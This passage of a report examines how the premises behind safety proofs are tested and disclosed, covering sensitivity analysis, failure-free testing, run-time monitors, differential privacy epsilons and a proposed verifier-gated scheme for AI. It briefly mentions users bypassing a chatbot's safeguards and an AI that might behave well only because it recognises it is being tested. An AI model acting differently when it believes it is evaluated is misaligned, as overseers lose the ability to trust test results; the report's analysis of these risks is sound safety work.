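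Leveson's complaint about the lack of evidence is harder to answer. Industries that use safety cases differ from those that don't in many other ways, so comparing their accident rates proves little. The 737 MAX was approved mainly against detailed rules and guidance, but its approval still depended on an untested belief, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

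## Testing whether a premise holds

An assessor who doubts a premise can test it instead of asking the company to defend it again. Some tests need only the formal text of the proof, while others need driving records, a second team or years of operation.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and vacuity checks | Premises and specification in formal language | An example in which they all apply, or a report that none exists |
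| Sensitivity analysis and reverse stress tests | The premises and their values | How far the values can move before the conclusion fails |
| Statistical choice of bounds | Recordings of ordinary operation | A range, and how often reality falls outside it |
| Search for counterexamples | Field records or a simulator | A case in which the premise is false |
| Independent re-analysis | The system and the safety property, without the developer's premises | A second set of premises to compare with the first |
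| Structured doubts | The safety case | A record of each doubt and its resolution |
| Failure-free testing | Hours of operation | An upper limit on the failure rate |
| Run-time monitor | The proved model and live measurements | A safe response when the two disagree |

### Premises that cannot all be true

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a water tank as its example. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the flow. The pipes can supply or drain at most 1 litre per second. The controller never chooses an inflow above (m − x)/ε, so the water can't pass the limit m before the next measurement. With a limit of 98 litres, a measurement every 2 seconds and 97 litres in the tank, it may let in at most (98 − 97)/2 = 0.5 litres per second.

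Suppose an engineer adds a premise that the inflow never drops below 0.5 litres per second, because a factory process upstream can't stop. At 97.5 litres, the controller may allow at most 0.25 litres per second. No flow satisfies both conditions, so the model contains no behaviour from that point on. Every statement about what happens next is then provable, including that the tank never overflows, even though the real tank keeps filling.

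To find contradictions among the premises, an engineer asks an automated solver for a behaviour that satisfies all of them, starting from each state the system could reach. If the solver proves that none exists, the premises conflict. If it finds one, they are consistent but may still be false.

A proof can succeed for an empty reason even when its premises are consistent. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example of a rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system that never receives a request satisfies this rule vacuously. The remedy is to look for an "interesting witness", a run that obeys the rule and contains a request. If no such run exists, the proof shows nothing about how the system handles requests.

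Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory and from early runs, so it doesn't show how many vacuous proofs reach a regulator. But anyone who has the formal files can check for vacuity with little effort, and an assessor could ask for a witness for every proved property.

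### How far the values can move

In a sensitivity analysis, an engineer changes the value of a premise until the conclusion fails, and reports the distance as a margin. Suppose the tank really holds 100 litres, and the proof used a limit of 98 to be safe. The worst case starts with a reading of 96 litres, the highest at which the controller may still choose the full inflow of 1 litre per second. If the sensor reads e litres too low and the next measurement comes after T seconds, the level reaches

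96 + e + T litres,

so the tank can overflow once e + T exceeds 4. With measurements every 2 seconds, the sensor can be wrong by 2 litres. With a perfect sensor, the measurement can come after 4 seconds instead of 2.

Each of these margins is correct only while the other premise holds. A sensor error of 1.5 litres and a gap of 3.5 seconds are both within their own margins, but together they bring the level to 101 litres. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 premises with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Engineers have to choose which premises to vary together, and the best candidates are those that a single event could upset at once. For example, a power fault could both slow the computer and disturb the sensor. On the 737 MAX, responding late also increased the strength the pilots needed.

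Bank supervisors use a related method. An ordinary stress test calculates the loss from a chosen scenario, such as a recession, while a reverse stress test starts with the loss and is used to find what could cause it. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports on an exercise in which 110 banks each had to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its main capital ratio by 3 percentage points. In Britain, the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) goes further and requires banks to test their business plans "to failure". They must identify circumstances that would make the plan unviable, assess how likely these are, and act if the risk is unacceptably high.

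One way to test a safety proof's premises is to start with the accident and work back to them. If the proof says a tank cannot overflow, an engineer would ask what could make it overflow and might think of rain, a stuck valve or foam that causes a false sensor reading, none of which appears in the proof's equations. This can reveal a missing premise, which varying the existing premises cannot do.

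But the bank or developer writes the scenario and can choose one so far-fetched that failure seems unlikely. ECB Banking Supervision found weaknesses in how banks translated their scenarios into financial effects and in how realistic their expected crisis responses were. A developer could be similarly unrealistic by counting on a remote operator to step in during a network failure that has also cut off the operator.

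### Ranges from recorded driving

Margins show how wrong a premise can be, but not how wrong it is likely to be. For that, somebody needs data. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and de Gelder (2022), in *A quantitative method to determine what collisions are reasonable forseeable and preventable*, proposed a way to calculate what is foreseeable:

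1. Sort traffic into types of situation, such as a vehicle ahead slowing down.
2. Count how often each type occurs. In 63 hours of recorded driving, there were 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead slowing down (20.6 per hour) and 297 cut-ins (4.71 per hour).
3. Choose a threshold. A type of situation that occurs less often than this is not reasonably foreseeable.
4. For the remaining types, fit a probability distribution to quantities such as speed and braking, and set the range so that cases outside it are rarer than the threshold.

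*Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data* (Nakamura, Muslim and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem, as does a chapter of JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*.

De Gelder left the threshold's value open, but the choice matters. Even at one case in 1,000 hours, 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would together meet ten cases a day that the proof doesn't cover.

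The end of the range also depends on the shape of the fitted curve where there are few or no observations. At 20.6 cases an hour, a threshold of one in 1,000 hours leaves out only one case in 20,600, but de Gelder had 1,300 cases.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes at 2 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so that about 30 of the 1,300 cases exceed 4 m/s². If the data follow a bell curve, braking above 8 m/s² occurs about once in 49 million hours. If the curve instead falls off exponentially above 4 m/s², with the same 30 cases and an average excess of 0.4 m/s², such braking occurs about once in 47,000 hours. The fleet of 1,000 cars would then encounter it every five days instead of every 13 years. The bell curve's average excess above 4 m/s² is 0.37 m/s², so close to 0.4 that 30 cases are far too few to tell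 the two curves apart.

An assessor can ask which curves the company tried and how the bound changes between them. The company may have to collect much more data, as de Gelder acknowledged, or base the bound on physical limits instead of a fitted curve.

### Looking for a counterexample

A single recorded case refutes a premise that something never happens. The simplest way to look for one is to search field records for any vehicle, patient or packet that breaks the rule. This search can find only what the sensors recorded, and records from one setting may be of little use in judging another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

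A simulator can produce situations that are too rare or dangerous to test on real roads. But random runs are inefficient because most are uneventful. Importance sampling draws the dangerous cases more often and corrects for this afterwards. If it makes a case 100 times as common as in real traffic, each crash in that case counts as one hundredth of a crash.

De Gelder used both kinds of sampling, with 10,000 runs each, to estimate how often a skilled human driver would crash. The estimates were about 3 crashes in 1,000 cut-ins and 2 in 10,000 cases where the vehicle ahead slowed down. The estimate for approaching a slower vehicle was about 5 in 100 million, so 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly have found no crash. Even with importance sampling, the margin of error was as large as the estimate.

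The simulated driver had an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds and could brake at up to 6 m/s². Those values are premises too, and more runs can't test them, because every run uses them. An assessor who wants to challenge a premise with a simulator first has to check that the premise isn't built into the simulator.

### A second team with its own premises

People who have worked with a premise for years may stop noticing it. A second team, given the system and the safety property but not the developer's premises, can write its own list for the assessor to compare with the developer's. If one team allowed a pilot four seconds to respond and the other allowed fifteen, the assessor knows to ask for evidence about response times, even without knowing which figure is right.

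Such work goes beyond a normal review. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that assessors review a developer's safety case rather than reconstruct it, but may commission independent and diverse analyses. These analyses could produce new evidence and lead to changes in the case.

Two teams working separately are less independent than they look. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, so that one program's errors wouldn't matter if the others were right. Reliability improved, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were harder for everybody.

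The experiments involved programmers, but safety analysts probably behave in much the same way. Suppose two teams each miss one false premise in ten. If they miss them independently, both miss one in 100. Now suppose 90% of the false premises are easy and each team misses 5% of those, while 10% are hard and each team misses 55%. Each team still misses one in ten overall, but both miss about one in 31 (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 0.033). A second team for the 737 MAX that used the FAA's guidance would probably have written down four seconds as well. It helps to choose people whose training and sources differ from the first team's, such as psychologists who study surprised pilots.

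### Recording doubts in the safety case

A reviewer's doubt can easily get lost in a meeting. Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for writing safety cases, keeps it in the document as a defeater. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out the procedure, which would work for the tank as follows:

1. A reviewer attaches a vague doubt to the claim that the level sensor is accurate to within 1 litre: "Something is missing here."
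2. Somebody sharpens it into a specific defeater: "Foam makes the sensor read 3 litres too low."
3. The developer investigates and adds the evidence beneath the defeater.
4. If the evidence confirms the defeater, the developer changes the tank or the argument. If the evidence refutes it, the defeater stays in the document as a comment for later readers. The developer may also accept a confirmed defeater as a residual doubt, provided that it is insignificant.

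Until this is finished, the method's software marks the claim about the sensor as "unsupported", along with every claim that relies on it, up to the top claim that the tank is safe. A confirmed defeater removes the support for the top claim without making it false.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend measures such as

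(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)),

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e|¬c) is its probability if c is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Boeing's simulator test would score badly on this measure. Boeing claimed that pilots would respond in time to a real MCAS fault, and its evidence was that pilots coped in a simulator without the other alarms. Because the test was so much easier than the real event, pilots might have had a 95% chance of coping in the simulator if the claim was true and an 80% chance if it was false. The score is then 0.15/1.75, or about 0.09. A test with all the alarms, with chances of perhaps 90% and 20%, would score 0.64. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer words like "low" and "high" to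 numbers. The measure is useful because anyone applying it has to ask how the test could have come out well if the premise were false.

Putting a number on the whole safety case is riskier. One method that Bloomfield and Rushby described multiplies together the confidence levels of the supporting claims. Five claims at 99% give 95.1%, and deleting one raises the result to 96.1%, so a developer could improve its score by leaving out a premise. They pointed out that the deletion would leave a gap in the argument, which the developer would have to repair. In August 2025 they stopped recommending this calculation for general use, after developing more precise ones.

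Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly left the systematic search for defeaters, or doubts about a claim, to other work, so a safety case may have no open defeaters only because nobody thought of them. The developer also has some freedom in deciding which doubts are insignificant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. It treats the remaining doubt as minor for the sake of the example, and notes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds for confidence.

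### Three billion hours without a failure

Some premises are failure rates, and testing can support only fairly modest ones. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 hours. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, a company would need three billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, one system would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 copies would take about 340 years.

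Butler and Finelli made the same point for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for somebody with no other information, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only a 50% chance of running as long again. They also cited data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

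Despite these results, a target of 10⁻⁹ is reasonable when each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that it corresponds to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But it is hard to show that a new system meets the target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

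Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators can approve them because there is already confidence in them before testing begins. If engineers have good reason to be 95% sure that a system has no critical faults, then after n hours without a failure, the next 10 × n hours will probably be free of critical failures too. Regulators also don't need assurance for a fleet's whole lifetime on the first day. About 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, and experience in service can then support the next stage.

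A proof can contribute to that earlier confidence, but only as far as its premises are justified. A company therefore can't use a proof to justify a short test if the proof depends on an event being rarer than any test could show. An assessor can quickly check a claimed rate by comparing it with 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Supporting the rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour in the second Therac-25 analysis would have taken 30,000 failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years on one machine.

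The formula is also generous, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the failure rate stays the same.

### Checking the model during operation

When nobody can establish a premise in advance, the system may be able to check it as it runs. ModelPlex, the method of Mitsch and Platzer, derives such a run-time monitor from the proved model. A theorem prover works out what must be true of two successive measurements if some behaviour of the model connects them, and simplifies the answer to arithmetic that a computer can check quickly. For the tank, the conditions are roughly these:

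- The controller chose a flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε.
- No more than ε seconds have passed since the last measurement.
- The new level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the time, and is not negative.

If all three hold, the proof applies to what the tank has just done. Suppose the controller measures 94 litres and lets in 1 litre per second. The level should be 96 litres two seconds later. If the sensor reads 97, something outside the model, such as a leaking valve, is adding half a litre per second. The monitor then triggers a fallback that closes the inlet and drains the tank at 1 litre per second, so the level falls.

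Engineers had used monitors with a fallback before ModelPlex, in an arrangement called Simplex. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors differ because they come with a proof of their own correctness and check the physical behaviour in the model as well as the controller's decisions. An engineer writing a monitor by hand might check the flow but forget the timing.

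Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor that accepted only a reading of precisely 96 litres would raise constant false alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to uncertain measurements. The developer then has to state how inaccurate the sensor can be, which is a further premise. The monitor can also miss a deviation that occurs between measurements, unless there is a limit on how quickly the real system can depart from the model.

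A monitor detects some false premises too late to help. For example, a car may find that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than assumed only when that vehicle does so, and by then the gap is too short. Other premises are never stated in a form that a computer could check. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the models AI systems learn from data often leave out operating limits and safety constraints. Such a model may capture that crashes are more common in poor visibility but not how safety changes as visibility gets worse. The developer would have to state the visibility that the safety argument requires and give the vehicle a way to measure it.

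A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. If the leak adds 1.5 litres per second instead of 0.5, the tank goes from 94 to 99 litres before the next measurement. The fallback drains only 1 litre per second, so the level keeps rising and the tank overflows two seconds later. The monitor has worked correctly, but no available action is safe. Mitsch and Platzer state that a guarantee is impossible if reality can differ from the model without limit. In that case, the fallback can only reduce the danger as early as possible.

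Many systems have no fallback as simple as a drain. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an infusion pump that shuts down may deprive a patient of a drug they need. Designers can keep a system further from danger to give the fallback time to work, but this reduces performance. A larger drain and a lower water limit would handle the bigger leak but leave less usable space in the tank. The engineer would still have to design for some largest possible leak, whose size is another premise the developer chooses.

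## Disclosing premises to regulators, buyers and the public

The engineer who designed the tank's drain had to choose a figure for the largest possible leak. A regulator needs that figure, and the reasons for it, to judge whether the tank is safe. The factory that installs the tank needs instructions to stay within it, or it may connect a supply pipe that can leak faster than the tank can drain. A plumber who has seen bigger leaks can object only if the figure is public.

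### Conditions that travel with railway equipment

An axle counter detects trains by counting the axles that enter and leave a stretch of track. If 40 have entered and 40 have left, the track is clear and the signals can let in another train. Counters occasionally miscount, so staff can reset them to zero. The supplier may be able to prove that its counter never shows an occupied track as clear, but only on the premise that nobody resets it while a train is there.

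Under EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, the supplier lists such premises in its safety case as "safety-related application conditions". A company that combines the counter with signals and points into a control system for small stations then writes its own safety case. For each of the supplier's conditions, it must either show that its system meets the condition or add the condition to its own list. It could meet the one about resets by making the system treat the track as occupied after each reset until a train has passed through slowly. If it passes the condition on instead, the condition goes into the railway's rule book, and a signaller must make sure somebody has checked the track before every reset.

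A premise of the supplier's proof then becomes a signaller's duty. This makes sense because the supplier doesn't control signallers. But the supplier has little reason to keep its list of conditions short, because adding one costs it almost nothing, while designing out the danger may be expensive.

Suppose a station uses twelve products with 40 conditions each. If the railway follows 99% of those 480 conditions, it breaks about five, probably without knowing which. Long lists also mix vital conditions with routine ones, so somebody who has read "staff must be competent" in twelve manuals may skim past a vital one about resets.

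### Components for an unknown car

A company that makes chips for brakes or airbags often doesn't know which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a chip a "safety element out of context". The chip maker guesses what the car will need and writes down its "assumptions of use", usually in a safety manual. For example, the manual might require a separate circuit that restarts the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes.

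The company that builds the brakes has to check each of these premises against its own design. If its restart circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the company can fit a faster one, ask for a different chip, or show that the brakes can safely do without the chip for that long. Showing this is much easier if the manual explains where the 10-millisecond figure came from.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, showed what can happen when nobody makes this check. Its navigation unit came from Ariane 4, and the unit's software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format with a maximum value of 32,767. The developers had left this conversion unprotected because Ariane 4 could not fly fast enough sideways to exceed that limit. Ariane 5 flew faster sideways, so the number overflowed, the main unit and its identical backup shut down, and the rocket broke up within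 a minute of launch.

According to the official inquiry, the companies had agreed on the premise, but the volume of documentation effectively hid it from outside reviewers. The companies had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so an engineer who read only the specification would have had no trajectory to compare with the limit.

### Three sets of documents for the regulator

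A regulator needs more detail than a buyer, including details that a manufacturer may want to hide from competitors. The European Commission's regulation on driverless vehicles, as adopted in 2022, divides the manufacturer's documents into three parts:

1. **The application** briefly describes the vehicle and its operational design domain. It becomes part of the approval.
2. **The formal package** goes to the approval authority, which uses it as the basis for its checks. It states the limits of the operational design domain, the working range of every input, and what the vehicle needs from remote operators, maintenance staff and roadside equipment.
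3. **The confidential material** contains the analysis of how the vehicle avoids or reduces hazards. The manufacturer keeps it but must let the authority inspect it, for instance at the company's engineering offices.

The second and third parts must remain available for ten years after production ends, so an investigator can still find out what the manufacturer believed when it designed the vehicle.

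For a driverless shuttle, the formal package would describe how the company derived its test situations. The analysis that identifies the relevant situations is in the confidential part, so the premise that cyclists ride no faster than 40 km/h might appear only there.

This arrangement deals with trade secrecy fairly well for the regulator, because the manufacturer has to show its analysis on request and the authority never holds a copy that could leak. But an inspector who reads the analysis at the company's offices has less time to think about it, and will find it harder to rerun a calculation, consult an outside expert or compare the analysis with a competitor's. The inspector also has to know what to ask for. Boeing kept important premises about MCAS in internal coordination sheets, and a right to inspect those sheets would have helped only an FAA engineer who suspected they mattered.

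Outsiders get very little information about the manufacturer's safety analysis. The assessor's full report to the authority includes a review of that analysis. The model form for the results attached to the certificate has headings for the test situations and the final judgement, but none for the review.

The regulation makes the whole hazard analysis confidential, although parts of it would be harmless to publish. A competitor could learn a lot from how a company's software recognises cyclists, but not much from knowing that the company tested speeds up to 40 km/h. Publishing that number would let a cycling group point out that some electric bicycles go faster.

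### What epsilon means

In differential privacy, a single published number can tell outsiders a great deal. Differential privacy is a mathematical property of software that collects or publishes data about people. The software adds randomness so that no result is much more likely because of any one person's data. The Greek letter epsilon (ε) sets how much more likely it can be:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

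where e is about 2.718. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy. The proof works for any value of epsilon, so the developer can pick the value and still truthfully say that the software is differentially private. Epsilon is thus part of the specification.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users have typed a certain word. Each phone flips its "yes" or "no" answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) before reporting it. When ε is 1, phones give the wrong answer 27% of the time. The company knows this rate, so it can correct the total without knowing which answers are wrong. The table assumes that 10,000 phones report and that 10% of users have typed the word.

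| Epsilon | Answers flipped | Typical error in the company's estimate | Chance that a user whose phone reports "yes" typed the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 10 percentage points | 11% |
| 1 | 27% | 1 percentage point | 23% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3 percentage points | 94% |
| 16 | 0.00001% | 0.3 percentage points | 99.9999% |

The same proof covers every row. At a value of 0.1, a "yes" reveals almost nothing about a user, but the company's estimate is useless. At 16, the estimate is good and the user has practically no protection. The company chooses the value and benefits from a high one, although users would benefit from a low one.

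Epsilon means little unless readers also know what unit the guarantee protects. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, give the example of a film recommendation service. If the service protects each viewing separately, it doesn't hide that somebody often watches pornography, but a guarantee with the same epsilon for the person's whole viewing history would. *We Need a Standard* (2025), which proposes a standard privacy label, notes that the unit is one of the things organisations still fail to communicate well.

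### Recovering Apple's numbers

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data from its users' devices. It did not publish its values of epsilon, despite requests from academics and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by decompiling the software, finding its configuration files, changing the settings and watching what the computer prepared to send to Apple.

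Each piece of data had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is in the range that researchers commonly use. But privacy losses add up. If a phone sends two reports about the same person, each with an epsilon of 1, the proof guarantees only an epsilon of 2 for both together. For the four kinds of data in Apple's first announcement, the daily limits were as follows:

| Data | Epsilon per report | Reports per day | Daily total |
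|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Apple renewed this allowance every day and let unused amounts accumulate, so the permitted total after 30 days was 480, which is too high for the mathematical guarantee to have any practical meaning.

These totals are upper limits, and the actual privacy loss may have been much smaller. On Macs, the feature for links into apps did not seem to work yet, which reduced the maximum daily loss there to 6. Apple also sent the reports without user or device identifiers, and Tang and colleagues left open how much that helped. They could not confirm from the compiled code that Apple's algorithms were correct.

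They also found that the numbers changed without notice. The permitted daily loss was at least 29 higher in a test version of the next iPhone system. A company can therefore disclose a premise and then make that disclosure false with its next software update.

Apple has since published some of its privacy parameters. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, an informal collection by the privacy researcher Desfontaines, includes values of 8 and 16 for features of Apple's Safari browser. The main list covers only projects that publish their privacy parameters and the unit they protect. Projects that only mention differential privacy appear at the end.

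### A public register of epsilons

Other organisations, like Apple, treated epsilon as an internal matter. In 2016 Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven organisations, all the ones they knew to be using differential privacy. The organisations did not agree on how to choose epsilon. One was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year, while another had a total of 0.1, which the interviewee called "an arbitrary choice". Some ran simulations to find a value that kept the results useful, or started from an earlier project's value. Only one approach, which started from what an attacker could do, put privacy ahead of useful results.

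Dwork and colleagues proposed a public Epsilon Registry. Each organisation would disclose its epsilon, the unit it protects, how quickly losses accumulate, and the total at which it stops using the data. It would also explain what assumptions it had made and how it had tested them. They argued that publishing epsilon places little burden on a company and does not endanger anybody's data. Most users would not understand the entries, but experts could use them to expose companies that offer little real protection.

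They doubted that companies would volunteer this information, so they called for a "right to know" law that would open companies' practices to scrutiny by researchers and regulators as well as customers. The current register is voluntary. Oblivious, an Irish data privacy company, built a prototype in 2024, and Harvard researchers helped turn it into a public website, which they announced in September 2025. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* lists Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office among the organisations that have reported their own uses.

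In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) describe how 16 practitioners tried a version of the registry with 21 entries. The practitioners judged more detailed entries to be better, which gives organisations some reason to be open. But the practitioners also feared that an entry could attract regulators' attention, and that popular but poor choices could become the standard.

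A voluntary register can include only what organisations are willing to disclose. Under *Transparency Tiers*, from OpenDP, the Harvard-led project that runs the website, an entry in the lowest tier needs only basic facts, such as who is using the data and why. Privacy-loss details are compulsory from the second tier. The register began as a list of epsilons, but an organisation can appear in it without disclosing its epsilon. In *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, a presentation on plans for NIST, the US standards institute, to host the register, Howarth (2026) says that editors will check whether entries are complete but not whether the privacy protection is good.

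NIST has also published advice for buyers. The agency says a lack of standards makes it hard to assess a software vendor's promise that nobody could identify a person in the data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out a pyramid of things to check. Epsilon and the unit are near the top, and the security of the raw data is near the bottom, because an epsilon of 0.1 doesn't help if an employee can copy the original records. The guidelines are voluntary, so a vendor can ignore them unless its customers insist.

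Openness can also harm the organisation that practises it. For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau protected people mainly by swapping some details between records, and it kept the rate of swapping secret. It later showed that this protection was weak. It used only the published tables to reconstruct a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted, then linked those records to commercial data and correctly identified 52 million people. The bureau therefore switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census and published its epsilon.

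Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, writes that the new figures were less accurate and their errors much more visible, which angered many users. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned added noise from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers, Dwork (2026) expects the ban to result in less useful statistics, weaker privacy or both. The dispute isn't only about disclosure, since differential privacy did make some figures worse. But users could see the noise and object to it, whereas few had objected to swapping at a rate they didn't know. Requiring everyone to disclose would at least remove the advantage of not disclosing.

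### What a list of axioms leaves out

Someone has to find a premise before anyone can disclose it, and proof assistants can automate part of that search. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the proof relies on, directly or through other theorems. The list for an ordinary mathematical proof usually contains no more than the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. If an engineer skipped a step and marked it as unfinished, the list also includes `sorryAx`. Rocq, another proof assistant, has a similar command. A reviewer can run the check in seconds, and it is a good way to catch an incomplete derivation.

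It is much less reliable for finding premises about the world, because an engineer can write the same premise in several ways. The lift from the start of the report can carry 630 kilograms, and its safety proof assumes that nobody weighs more than 75 kilograms.

| How the engineer writes the limit | Where a reader can find it |
|---|---|
| As an axiom: every passenger weighs at most 75 kg. | In Lean's list of axioms |
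| As a condition: if eight passengers each weigh at most 75 kg, they can ride safely. | In the theorem's own wording |
| In a definition: a "passenger" is a person who weighs at most 75 kg. | Only in the definition |

When the limit is part of the definition of "passenger", the theorem reads "any eight passengers can ride safely", and the list of axioms shows nothing unusual. Lean correctly omits the limit from that list, because a definition only names something and can't be false. But the file doesn't state the assumption that everyone who steps into the lift fits this definition, and that assumption could be false.

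Moving a limit from an axiom into a definition therefore shortens the list but makes the lift no safer. A regulator that asked only for the list would encourage engineers to do this, even if nobody meant to deceive it. The reviewer also has to read the definitions that the theorem uses, and the definitions behind those, until every term refers to something a person could check in the real lift. In a large project this can take days, and it needs somebody who knows both Lean and lifts. seL4's developers save their readers much of this work by explaining in plain language what their hardware model leaves out. The reviewer can skip the proof itself, which is usually by far the longest part, because the computer has already checked it.

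## Safety proofs proposed for AI and what they assume

A reviewer can check the premise of the lift's proof with a set of scales. Some researchers want safety proofs for AI systems that run power grids, give medical advice or design DNA. Those proofs would rest on premises about human bodies, whole economies and what people do with a chatbot's answers.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argued that testing alone can't justify high confidence in the most capable systems. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day. An AI might also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

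### A checker between the AI and the world

Under this plan, an AI's output takes effect only after it passes a check. The check uses a specification, an environment model and a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that the output meets the specification according to the model. One of the paper's eight examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. With an invented risk limit, it might work like this:

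1. The AI proposes to make a certain DNA sequence.
2. The environment model predicts what the resulting molecules could do in a human body.
3. The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that they cause disease.
4. The verifier tries to prove that the sequence stays within this limit. The machine makes the DNA only if the proof succeeds.

Nobody has to understand how the AI works, because the verifier checks only what it proposes.

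Dalrymple and colleagues ranked environment models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column below adds what someone would still have to believe at each level.

| Level | Environment model | Remaining belief about the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Premises about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design. | The world resembles the training data. |
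| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | It is right in situations that nobody has compared with reality. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models. Developers can test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. | It is also right where scientists have no model. |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | The experts noticed everything that matters. |
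| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The known laws are accurate wherever the system operates. |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. | None |

Engineers can write a model by hand for something like an aircraft controller, which makes the model's premises easier to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that this would work for an economy or an ecosystem, where a machine would have to learn the model. One system can also combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser model of the people around it.

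They ranked specifications and verifiers too. The highest specification would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

Under their definition, acceptable risk "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also want developers to state every premise, so that regulators and the public can challenge it. But the definition doesn't include collective deliberation about the environment model. A citizens' panel could set the limit for the DNA machine at one in a million, and the developer could still supply the model that calculates the risk. If that model underestimated the risk a hundredfold, the machine could make DNA with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing disease.

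### One error in a million steps

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that environment models contain errors and want the guarantee to allow for them. They give a simple example. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) If a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps according to the model, it should do so in reality with probability at least

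(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An AI that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. The table shows how much of the guarantee is left by then. It also shows how many test steps without a model error would support each value of ε with 95% confidence, using the 3/n rule for failure-free testing.

| ε | Guarantee over a million steps | Error-free test steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.005% | 300,000 |
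| 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 3 million |
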